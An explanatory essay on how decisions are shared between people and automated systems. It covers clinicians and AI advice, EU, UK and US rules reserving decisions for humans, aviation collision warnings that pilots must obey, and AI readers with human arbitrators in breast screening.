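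Even so, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well in several studies. The knee and ECG data come from a larger project that tried both orders. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy in that project was higher when the AI's answer came first than when the doctor's did, and higher than that of either the doctors or the AI alone. The order may therefore explain why the same kinds of task showed complementarity here but a shortfall in the counts above.

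In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores differed by only three points between doctors who saw the AI's view first and those who saw it later, which could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 16 points, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

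Seeing the AI's answer first may mainly make doctors more willing to accept it, which would explain these results. That helps when the AI is better than they are, as it was in both studies. The radiologists who had already committed to an answer rejected a lot of good advice. If the AI is worse than the doctor, this willingness should do harm, and forming a view first should offer some protection.

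The heart-sound study contradicts that last prediction. Schlicker and colleagues expected people who answered first to be better at resisting bad advice, but found no overall difference between the groups. When the AI was always wrong, those who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first and then repeatedly seeing the AI disagree may have reduced people's confidence. But each group had only 24 people, and the comparison used ten recordings, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

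Whether doctors should give their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer probably also depends on the task. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining doctors' and AI's judgments, and none was best for every task. A hospital therefore can't assume that asking the doctor first will make the final decisions more accurate. It would have to try both orders with its own staff and AI.

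Asking the doctor first may still help a hospital monitor its AI. As the AI in the heart-sound study deteriorated, its answers would have differed from the participants' first answers more and more often. Anyone tracking those disagreements could have noticed the fault, even though most participants did not. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such problems. They add that making an independent assessment may help doctors keep their skills.

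Answering first may add only a little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

If doctors record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a hospital can also settle disagreements without asking the same doctor to reconsider. In *Beyond AI advice*, using an independent tie-breaker led to more accurate decisions than the advisor design in every data set. The researchers attribute this to people not being good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

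## Laws that reserve the final decision for a person

A hospital or public agency cannot always choose the most accurate design, because some laws require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and others require that a person make the decision.

The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications and recognising faces, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

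### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

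The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The overseer could be the doctor treating the patient, a supervisor or a separate monitoring team.

Neither article specifies when an overseer should override the system or how much doubt is required. They impose no general duty to check every output or to judge the case before seeing the system's answer. The system may even act by default, as long as someone can step in.

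A power to override therefore differs from a strict override rule, because Article 14 allows a doctor to change her mind after seeing the output and accept it. Of the five designs described earlier, only a strict deference rule seems to conflict with the article, because staff who must accept every output cannot reverse any. An overseer could have the power that Article 14 requires whether she accepted every output, always kept her own answer or settled every dispute correctly.

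Automation bias is the only human error the article names, although the radiologists who read knee scans lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

### When it applies

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. These are the current dates:

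| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private clinic that installs an AI scan reader in early 2028 could use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

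### Two people to confirm a face match

The act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The organisation may act on a match only if both people confirm it. Unlike in arbitration, nobody breaks the tie if they disagree. The rule gives neither person a role when the system misses a match.

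Suppose two people must confirm each match, and each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. Requiring both confirmations protects people from false identifications but loses some correct ones. The share of false matches confirmed is probably higher than 4%, because both checkers know that the system has reported a match and may be looking at the same blurred image. If they always made the same mistakes, the second check would catch no false matches that the first had missed.

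EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Yet a false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police use such a system on recorded material, Article 26 still generally requires them to seek authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output.

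### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK GDPR, the UK's data protection law, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". This definition comes from Articles 22A to 22D, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added and which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The articles apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone.

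Organisations may generally make such decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Those decisions require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If an organisation relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

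A UK lender can therefore let software refuse a loan and involve a person only if the applicant objects. Article 14 covers human intervention while the system is running, whereas the UK safeguards let the affected person request it after the decision.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), but the ICO must also produce a code that courts must take into account.

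Employers seem to misjudge how much their staff are involved in hiring decisions. Many told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

The 2025 act sets an easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An overseer who could override the machine but never looked at a case would probably pass this test and fail the ICO's.

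### US laws on refusing medical care

Several US states allow health insurers to refuse payment for care as medically unnecessary only if a clinician makes the decision. Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, "exercise independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rule took effect in July 2026 and also covers requests for approval before treatment, according to a summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). Earlier drafts dealt specifically with AI, as the AMA's *State legislative update* explains, but the final law applies whether or not the insurer uses it.

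California's 2024 law on AI in medical necessity reviews allows only a licensed physician or another competent health care provider to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Washington adopted a similar rule in 2026, and Utah will require independent medical judgment starting in January 2027, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

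These rules apply only to refusals. If software recommends refusing care and the clinician disagrees, the patient gets the care, but the clinician may never see a case that the software would approve and the clinician would refuse. The override works in one direction, like Allegheny County's extra approval for cancelling an investigation. Legislators presumably consider a wrongful refusal worse than an unnecessary payment.

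The Arizona statute does not require the medical director to judge the case before seeing a recommendation, and its "not solely" wording lets the director rely partly on that recommendation. A director who almost always agreed after a quick look might be hard to detect. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* reports that Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics. Those figures alone will not show how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

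### The argument for human authority

The usual argument for these laws is that when a decision does serious harm, the victim should be able to hold someone responsible, and a machine cannot pay damages or lose its licence to practise. But it would be unfair to blame a doctor for a decision she had no power to change, so she must be able to overrule the machine. This is a good reason to give her that power, but a weaker reason to make her check every case, because a court could instead hold the hospital responsible for the system it chose.

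The people affected also deserve reasons. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to a clinician's ability to explain her choice of treatment to the patient, and give this as one reason not to treat clinicians and AI systems as equal authorities. A patient cannot easily challenge a score that comes without an explanation. However, if a doctor accepted the score because the system is usually right, that is her real reason, and any medical explanation she adds may be one she thought of afterwards.

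Finally, a person may notice something the system was not built to take into account. Pozzi and colleagues point out that patients sometimes describe an illness in ways that do not fit a system's diagnostic categories. How much a person can add depends on the task. Allegheny's screeners knew details of the call that the score left out, but a radiologist who sees only the scan the AI analysed has less to add.

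If these premises are right, a person should be able to decide against the machine. It does not follow that her first judgment should stand, because she can still take responsibility, give reasons and notice omissions after seeing the machine's answer.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people had not shown they could provide the oversight these policies relied on. The research indicated that people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong and that their overrides could make decisions worse.

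Green thinks such policies can do more harm than having no safeguard, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can defend the algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks it, then blame that employee when something goes wrong. The employee would be responsible without having real control, which the argument from responsibility was supposed to prevent.

Green proposes conditions for adopting algorithms rather than letting machines decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

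People sometimes oversee AI well. The endoscopists who judged bowel lesions with an AI were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that oversight works. But participants in the heart-sound study often followed an AI that was always wrong, so a legislature cannot assume that oversight will work.

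Supporters can also reply that the law demands more than a human presence, since Article 26 requires the overseer to have competence, training, authority and support. But these requirements do not show how many errors she will catch, and formal authority may not be enough either. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the people with the power to override are the ones who get penalised in practice. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not define the word. Regulators would answer much of Green's objection if they demanded evidence that overseers catch errors.

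There may also be reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their case, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good argument for the UK's right to contest a decision, but a less convincing one for having a radiologist check thousands of scans from patients she will never meet.

### When a doctor overrides, or follows, and is wrong

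A doctor who has the legal power to override a system may still face a negligence claim for doing so. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines how English courts might handle such a claim. Under the test from the 1957 *Bolam* case, a doctor who makes a mistake is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Since the *Bolitho* case in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis.

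Existing law gives doctors no general duty to follow AI, and Berz proposes how courts should apply that law when a doctor overrides a system that turns out to have been right. Berz argues that the doctor is not liable just because the system is more accurate than the average doctor, since it may not be more accurate than this doctor or with this kind of patient. Under the proposal, the doctor might have a duty to follow the system's output if the system had regulatory approval, suited the patient and was endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the NHS. The doctor would also need to be able to understand, in medical terms, why the system produced that output. Even then, the doctor could depart from it for a good reason, such as a known weakness of the system.

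A court could learn more from a joint record than from average accuracy. The radiologists who read knee scans were less accurate than the AI overall, but they were right in nearly half of the disputes where they kept their own answer. It would be hard to call that choice unreasonable based on those numbers alone. If doctors were right only 5% of the time when they overruled a system, a court might expect a much better explanation.

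Suppose a tool misses a brain tumour and the doctor, relying on it, orders no further tests. Berz thinks following an endorsed system would normally count as reasonable. The doctor could still be liable if she used the system outside its intended purpose, ignored its stated limitations or disregarded symptoms that contradicted it. When an error could be serious and the system doesn't give an understandable basis for its answer, she may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or laboratory test independently supports the answer, relying on it is easier to defend.

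Once NICE endorses a tool, a doctor has an initial defence if sued for following it, but has to explain any decision to depart from it. Fear of lawsuits could push doctors to follow the machine whenever they are unsure. A hospital could then gradually move towards a deference rule, even though its written policy still gave doctors the final say.

Good records would help a doctor defend either choice. Berz argues that courts may hold missing records against a hospital that had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. Article 26 will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these may not show what the doctor thought. A hospital could also record her first answer, her final decision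 and her reasons. Once the correct diagnoses were known, it could use these records to check whether its doctors' overrides were helping patients.

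## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must follow

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override high-risk systems, but airline pilots must follow a collision warning in the cockpit even when it contradicts the air traffic controller. This is close to a deference rule in which the controller is the human who gives way, and it is as simple as any rule that gives the human the final say.

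The warnings come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). International rules use a more general name, airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). TCAS runs fixed calculations and does not learn from data.

### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay before each reply, and the closing speed from the change in distance. It uses these to recalculate every second the time until the aircraft are closest, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a collision near Überlingen.

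If two aircraft above 20,000 feet are likely to pass too close to each other, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This alert tells them to look out for the other aircraft. About 13 seconds later, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which pilots must follow. At lower altitudes, this advisory may come only 15 seconds before the closest approach.

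The time estimate is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. When the warnings sounded near Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. At that speed they would meet in 36 seconds, which is how long they took to collide.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS never gives instructions to turn, and it measures the other aircraft's direction too imprecisely for pilots to base a turn on it. Pilots are expected to start the manoeuvre within five seconds and usually aim to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If the danger persists, TCAS can give an instruction to climb or descend faster or, under certain conditions, reverse the two directions.

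### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and their paths crossed at right angles.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years, so he was working alone at two desks and on two radio frequencies. Because of technical work that night, he had no visual conflict alert on his screen and no direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to call him. The BFU reconstructed what happened next from flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS data:

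| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear the "traffic" alert. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS warns the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the controls forward to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb warning. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
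| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left. |
| 22 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they do. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio. The controller is dealing with a third aircraft and does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS warns the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The copilot points this out, but the aircraft keeps descending. |
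| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people died. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first warnings accurately.

The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust the controller, who had told them about the other aircraft and how to avoid it before the climb warning sounded. The BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. They had passed a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator.

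TCAS also did not reverse its warnings, because it could do so only if the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart. These two were descending at almost the same rate and were within 100 feet of each other. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have told the Boeing's crew to climb instead. EUROCONTROL's analysis found that this would have separated the aircraft if the crew had complied.

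### Rules before and after the collision

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS in its main operating procedures as an aid and left pilots free to choose how to avoid a collision. The procedures did not cover what to do when a TCAS warning contradicted a controller. ICAO's 1997 training guidance did advise pilots to follow TCAS in that situation, but it was in an attachment to a letter.

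The Tupolev's manual was contradictory. It described looking out of the window and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS warning. The BFU counted unclear and contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

The same problem had arisen in January 2001, when two airliners nearly collided over Japan and people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) identifies two factors in both that accident and the Überlingen collision: a controller's instruction conflicted with a warning, and a crew flew in the opposite direction to the warning. The Japanese investigators' report, which called for clearer rules, is dated 11 days after the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), already in preparation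 when the collision happened, also described an incident in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of a warning.

In August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) urged governments to ensure that pilots followed TCAS even when a controller instructed otherwise. The next year, ICAO strengthened its operating procedures and required airlines to cover collision avoidance in their manuals. By 2007, the procedures required pilots to "follow the RA [resolution advisory] even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction (quoted in EUROCONTROL, 2007). The Swiss aviation office, FOCA, describes the same duty in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

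Once a pilot reports following a warning, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it clear of other aircraft until the manoeuvre is over. This was already the rule in 2002, but it depended on the controller hearing the pilot's report.

### Why the machine has priority

Pilots have no time to settle a disagreement any other way, such as by having a third person study the situation and decide. The controller's first instruction to the Tupolev took almost eight seconds to say, and the crew had 36 seconds between the climb warning and the collision.

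The two crews' actions also have to fit together. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, they would have been safe. They would probably also have been safe if both had relied on the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below it.

A rule that only some crews follow is therefore dangerous. Suppose that 90% of crews follow TCAS when it contradicts the controller, 10% follow the controller, and each crew decides independently. In 18% of encounters between two such crews, one will follow TCAS and the other the controller. If half of crews follow TCAS, this will happen in 50% of encounters. Not all of these aircraft would collide, but the crews would lose the protection of a coordinated manoeuvre. ICAO warns that a crew that ignores its TCAS warning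 can leave the other aircraft less protected than if the first aircraft had no TCAS, because the other aircraft's TCAS then has fewer manoeuvres to choose from.

Having a single authority helps aircraft coordinate. Either the controller or TCAS could fill that role, but TCAS is the better choice because its information is more up to date. The Zurich radar display refreshed every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent became clear on the screen only eight seconds before the collision. The controller also received no automatic notice of the TCAS warnings. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, states that TCAS takes precedence mainly because its information is more accurate.

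TCAS also gives these warnings only when the usual ways of keeping aircraft apart seem to have failed. A controller who is right in almost every ordinary case may still be a poor guide in the few cases where a warning sounds. As with the doctors and their AI tools, average accuracy matters less than accuracy in the cases where the human and the machine disagree.

### Exceptions left to pilots

Pilots may disregard a warning if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's amended procedure, *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, still lets them use their "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. Warnings about the ground or sudden changes in wind take priority over TCAS warnings. TCAS also stops issuing instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is below about 1,000 feet.

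These exceptions exist because TCAS calculates the paths of other aircraft and has little other information. For example, it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it doesn't assess whether a damaged plane can climb. In such cases the pilot may have information that the machine lacks, as Allegheny County's call screeners did.

US guidance from 2001 also let pilots disregard a warning if they could definitely see the other aircraft and were sure they would stay clear of it. This exception is riskier. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but nobody could reliably judge its height or path by eye in the dark. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final say, but noted that they had no better basis for a decision than TCAS. It recommended that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a warning.

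### How often pilots comply

Pilots often fail to follow the warnings correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed 1,176 initial warnings that lasted at least eight seconds, using 12 months of radar data from more than nine million flight hours in busy European airspace. Their summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of these warnings and ignored or flew opposite to 58%. IFATCA's reminder to pilots and controllers, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

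The 38% figure probably makes pilots look worse than they are. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then manoeuvres as trained will not quite reach the required rate of climb or descent within eight seconds. If the aircraft was descending when the climb warning came, it may still be descending at that point. Results were much better after 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the warnings incorrectly.

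The danger this causes is harder to judge. Aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the warnings correctly, but FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study could not support statistically significant conclusions about safety. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received a warning, so a pilot who ignored it was not disrupting a pair of coordinated warnings. The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so it can't show how many had a good reason.

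Airline pilots generally complied with the warnings better than cargo, military and business pilots. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance measures to its data dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could monitor their own crews. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends technical help, including a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

### ACAS X

A newer system, ACAS X, is designed to give fewer needless warnings. TCAS applies rules written by engineers, while ACAS X looks up its response in a table that its developers computed in advance from a model of how aircraft move. In March 2022, ICAO adopted standards for ACAS X that applied from that November. The standards allow airlines to use it instead of the current version of TCAS, and the two systems can coordinate with each other.

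ICAO expected ACAS X to reduce near mid-air collisions by about 20%. The warnings look the same to pilots, and ICAO planned no change to the procedures for responding to them, so a crew with ACAS X has the same duty to follow a warning when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Fewer needless warnings might make pilots more willing to comply, but the forecast does not measure that effect.

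### The Alton Towers crash

In June 2015, a computer stopped a train on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, because an empty train had stalled on the track ahead. Staff thought it was a false alarm and overrode the stop. The train, with 16 people on board, hit the empty one, and two passengers each lost a leg.

The crash shows how dangerous it can be to override a safety stop without checking what caused it. It isn't evidence about how well people oversee AI, because the computer was a conventional safety control that kept trains apart. One crash also can't show how often such stops are false alarms, and staff need a way to restart a ride after one. Unlike the pilots over Überlingen, the ride's staff had time to check. A rule requiring them to confirm that the track was clear before restarting the ride could have prevented the crash and still left them the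 final say.

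## Breast screening with an AI reader and human arbitrators

A breast screening service can refer a disagreement to someone else because mammograms don't need a decision within seconds. Many European services did this before they had AI. Under double reading, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides.

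Some NHS services arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree on it. The two readings may not be independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers five NHS services, and at four of them one reader could see the other's opinion.

AI can replace the second reader, with arbitrators settling disagreements between the AI and the first reader. It can also be an extra reader, so that people look again at any scan that only the AI would recall. Or it can do triage, sorting scans by risk to decide how many people read each one. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, adds a more limited use, in which the AI only marks suspicious areas and people make every decision.

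### AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the first of these uses on the records of 50,000 women who had attended two NHS centres in London years earlier. They ran a Google AI tool on the scans. The tool could not process about 9% of them, including scans of women with breast implants, which left 45,602 women.

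The researchers compared two pathways for each woman. The human pathway used both readers' original decisions, and the AI pathway replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 examined the scans together and agreed on a decision, which happened 8,732 times. These decisions could not affect the women's care, but the researchers could check them against what had happened to the women since.

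The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan. Of the 723 women with cancer, the original screening detected it in 352. Another 136 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next appointment. The other 235 had a next-round cancer, found at the next screening about three years later.

Many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans for 46 of them and found no sign of cancer in 19, while 8 were clear misses. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that lead to a recall, looks low in the NHS study because many of the cancers it counts were not visible on the scan. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled.

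| | Centre 1, human pathway | Centre 1, AI pathway | Centre 2, human pathway | Centre 2, AI pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases needing arbitration | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Women recalled | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Across both centres, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. The study's main test was whether the AI pathway was "non-inferior", defined as no more than five percentage points worse, and it was non-inferior on both measures. Five points is a generous margin for specificity, since it would have allowed over 2,200 extra false alarms among these women, but the AI pathway produced slightly fewer false alarms than the pathway without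 AI.

Arbitrations more than doubled at Centre 1, which arbitrated only disagreements. The AI disagreed with the first reader more often than the second human reader had, perhaps partly because the second reader had often seen the first reader's opinion. Centre 2 already arbitrated every proposed recall, so the AI increased its arbitration workload less.

The AI pathway halved the number of ordinary readings, but an arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. Warren and colleagues assumed it takes five times as long, and estimated that the pathway saved 36% of reading time at Centre 1 and 44% at Centre 2. Those percentages seem to leave out the time the human pathway spent on arbitration. With that time included, the same figures give a saving of about a third at each centre, and slightly less if people also have to read the scans the AI cannot handle.

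The result may not carry over to every clinic. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the tool came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of those in the NHS programme. Sensitivity on Siemens images was lower with the AI than without it, though that comparison included only 35 cancers. A much larger trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

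### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Before arbitration, the AI pathway looked much better at finding cancers early. These are the numbers of women with cancer whom at least one reader flagged, and the numbers still recalled after arbitration, worked out from the study's percentages:

| When doctors found the cancer | Human pathway, flagged | Human pathway, recalled | AI pathway, flagged | AI pathway, recalled |
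|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The human pathway starts with all 352 cancers found at that screening because the original readers found them. Among the cancers that surfaced later, the AI pathway flagged 124 and the human pathway 51. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21, which reduced the AI pathway's apparent lead from 73 cancers to ten in more than 45,000 women.

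As intended, arbitration in the AI pathway also cut the share of women without cancer who faced a recall from 11.8% to 3.2%. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer and on 93 who did, so 96% of these decisions were right, if a needless recall counts the same as a missed cancer.

Of those 93 women, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The other 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, which shows that arbitrators can dismiss a cancer their colleagues detected.

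The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had correctly advised recall but marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked inside the box would have found nothing suspicious. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas, and an arbitrator who saw that some boxes were wrong may have doubted them all. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had correctly marked only one of each woman's cancers.

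A recall would not have guaranteed a diagnosis either. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that readers in a Swiss programme had noticed something at the previous screening in 26.1% of interval cancers and discussed it at a consensus meeting. They had investigated 13.5% of all the interval cancers further and still not found the disease. So the arbitrators could have gained at most 93 diagnoses by trusting the AI, and probably far fewer. The Swiss figures also show that panels dismissed correct suspicions raised by human readers.

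### AI as an extra reader

An AI added as an extra reader cannot overrule a cancer finding that two people have already made, so it carries less risk than an AI that replaces a human reader, but it adds work. De Vries and colleagues in Scotland, and Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this with different AI tools on women who were attending screening at the time.

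| | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Cancers found by ordinary double reading | 106 | 105 |
| Extra cancers found through the AI | 11 (+10.4%) | 10 (+9.5%) |
| Extra cases for people to review | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 149 |

In both Scotland and Germany, the first two readers worked without seeing the AI's answer. Two or three senior readers did the extra reviews in Scotland. In Germany, the two readers and a programme director held a consensus meeting to consider cases flagged by the AI or either radiologist.

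The Scottish readers recalled 4% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and one in five of those recalled had cancer. The German panel recalled 17%, and about one in fifteen of those had cancer. The tools and populations differed, so these figures do not show that the Scottish readers judged better. The Scottish readers may also have missed more cancers among the women they did not recall, and neither study had followed the women long enough to find out.

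In the Scottish reviews, the readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the scans. They recalled fewer than 1% of the women concerned, though three of the seven they did recall had cancer. Among the women they did not recall, the reason in just over half the cases was that the scan looked much the same as an earlier one. In another 30%, the area the AI had marked looked benign. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers were able to override the AI critically. That may be right, but speed does not show whether a dismissal was correct, and the NHS study found its 93 overruled cancers only because it had years of follow-up.

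The service can also adjust how readily the AI flags a scan. With a stricter setting, the Scottish readers would have had 896 scans to review instead of 1,345 and would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. In a simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed, and the senior readers still reviewed the scans that only the AI would recall. This found all the same cancers, including the extra 11, with 19% to 31% fewer human readings, depending on how many people took part in each review. A simulation cannot show whether the first reader would become less careful knowing that no second person would check most of the scans.

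Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Germany were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Some cancers of this kind might never have harmed the woman, and detecting one of those is called overdiagnosis. The 11 extra cancers in Scotland looked more serious, since seven were invasive and three of the other four were high-grade.

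The German study also shows that a service could miss some cancers by removing a radiologist. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers, all 13 of which radiologists found. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would have found the 10 extra cancers but missed four or five others. The net gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

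### Radiologists who see the AI's marks from the start

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, who made every decision about recall. The trial therefore combined triage with an advisor design, rather than comparing a human answer with a machine answer. The control group had ordinary double reading without AI.

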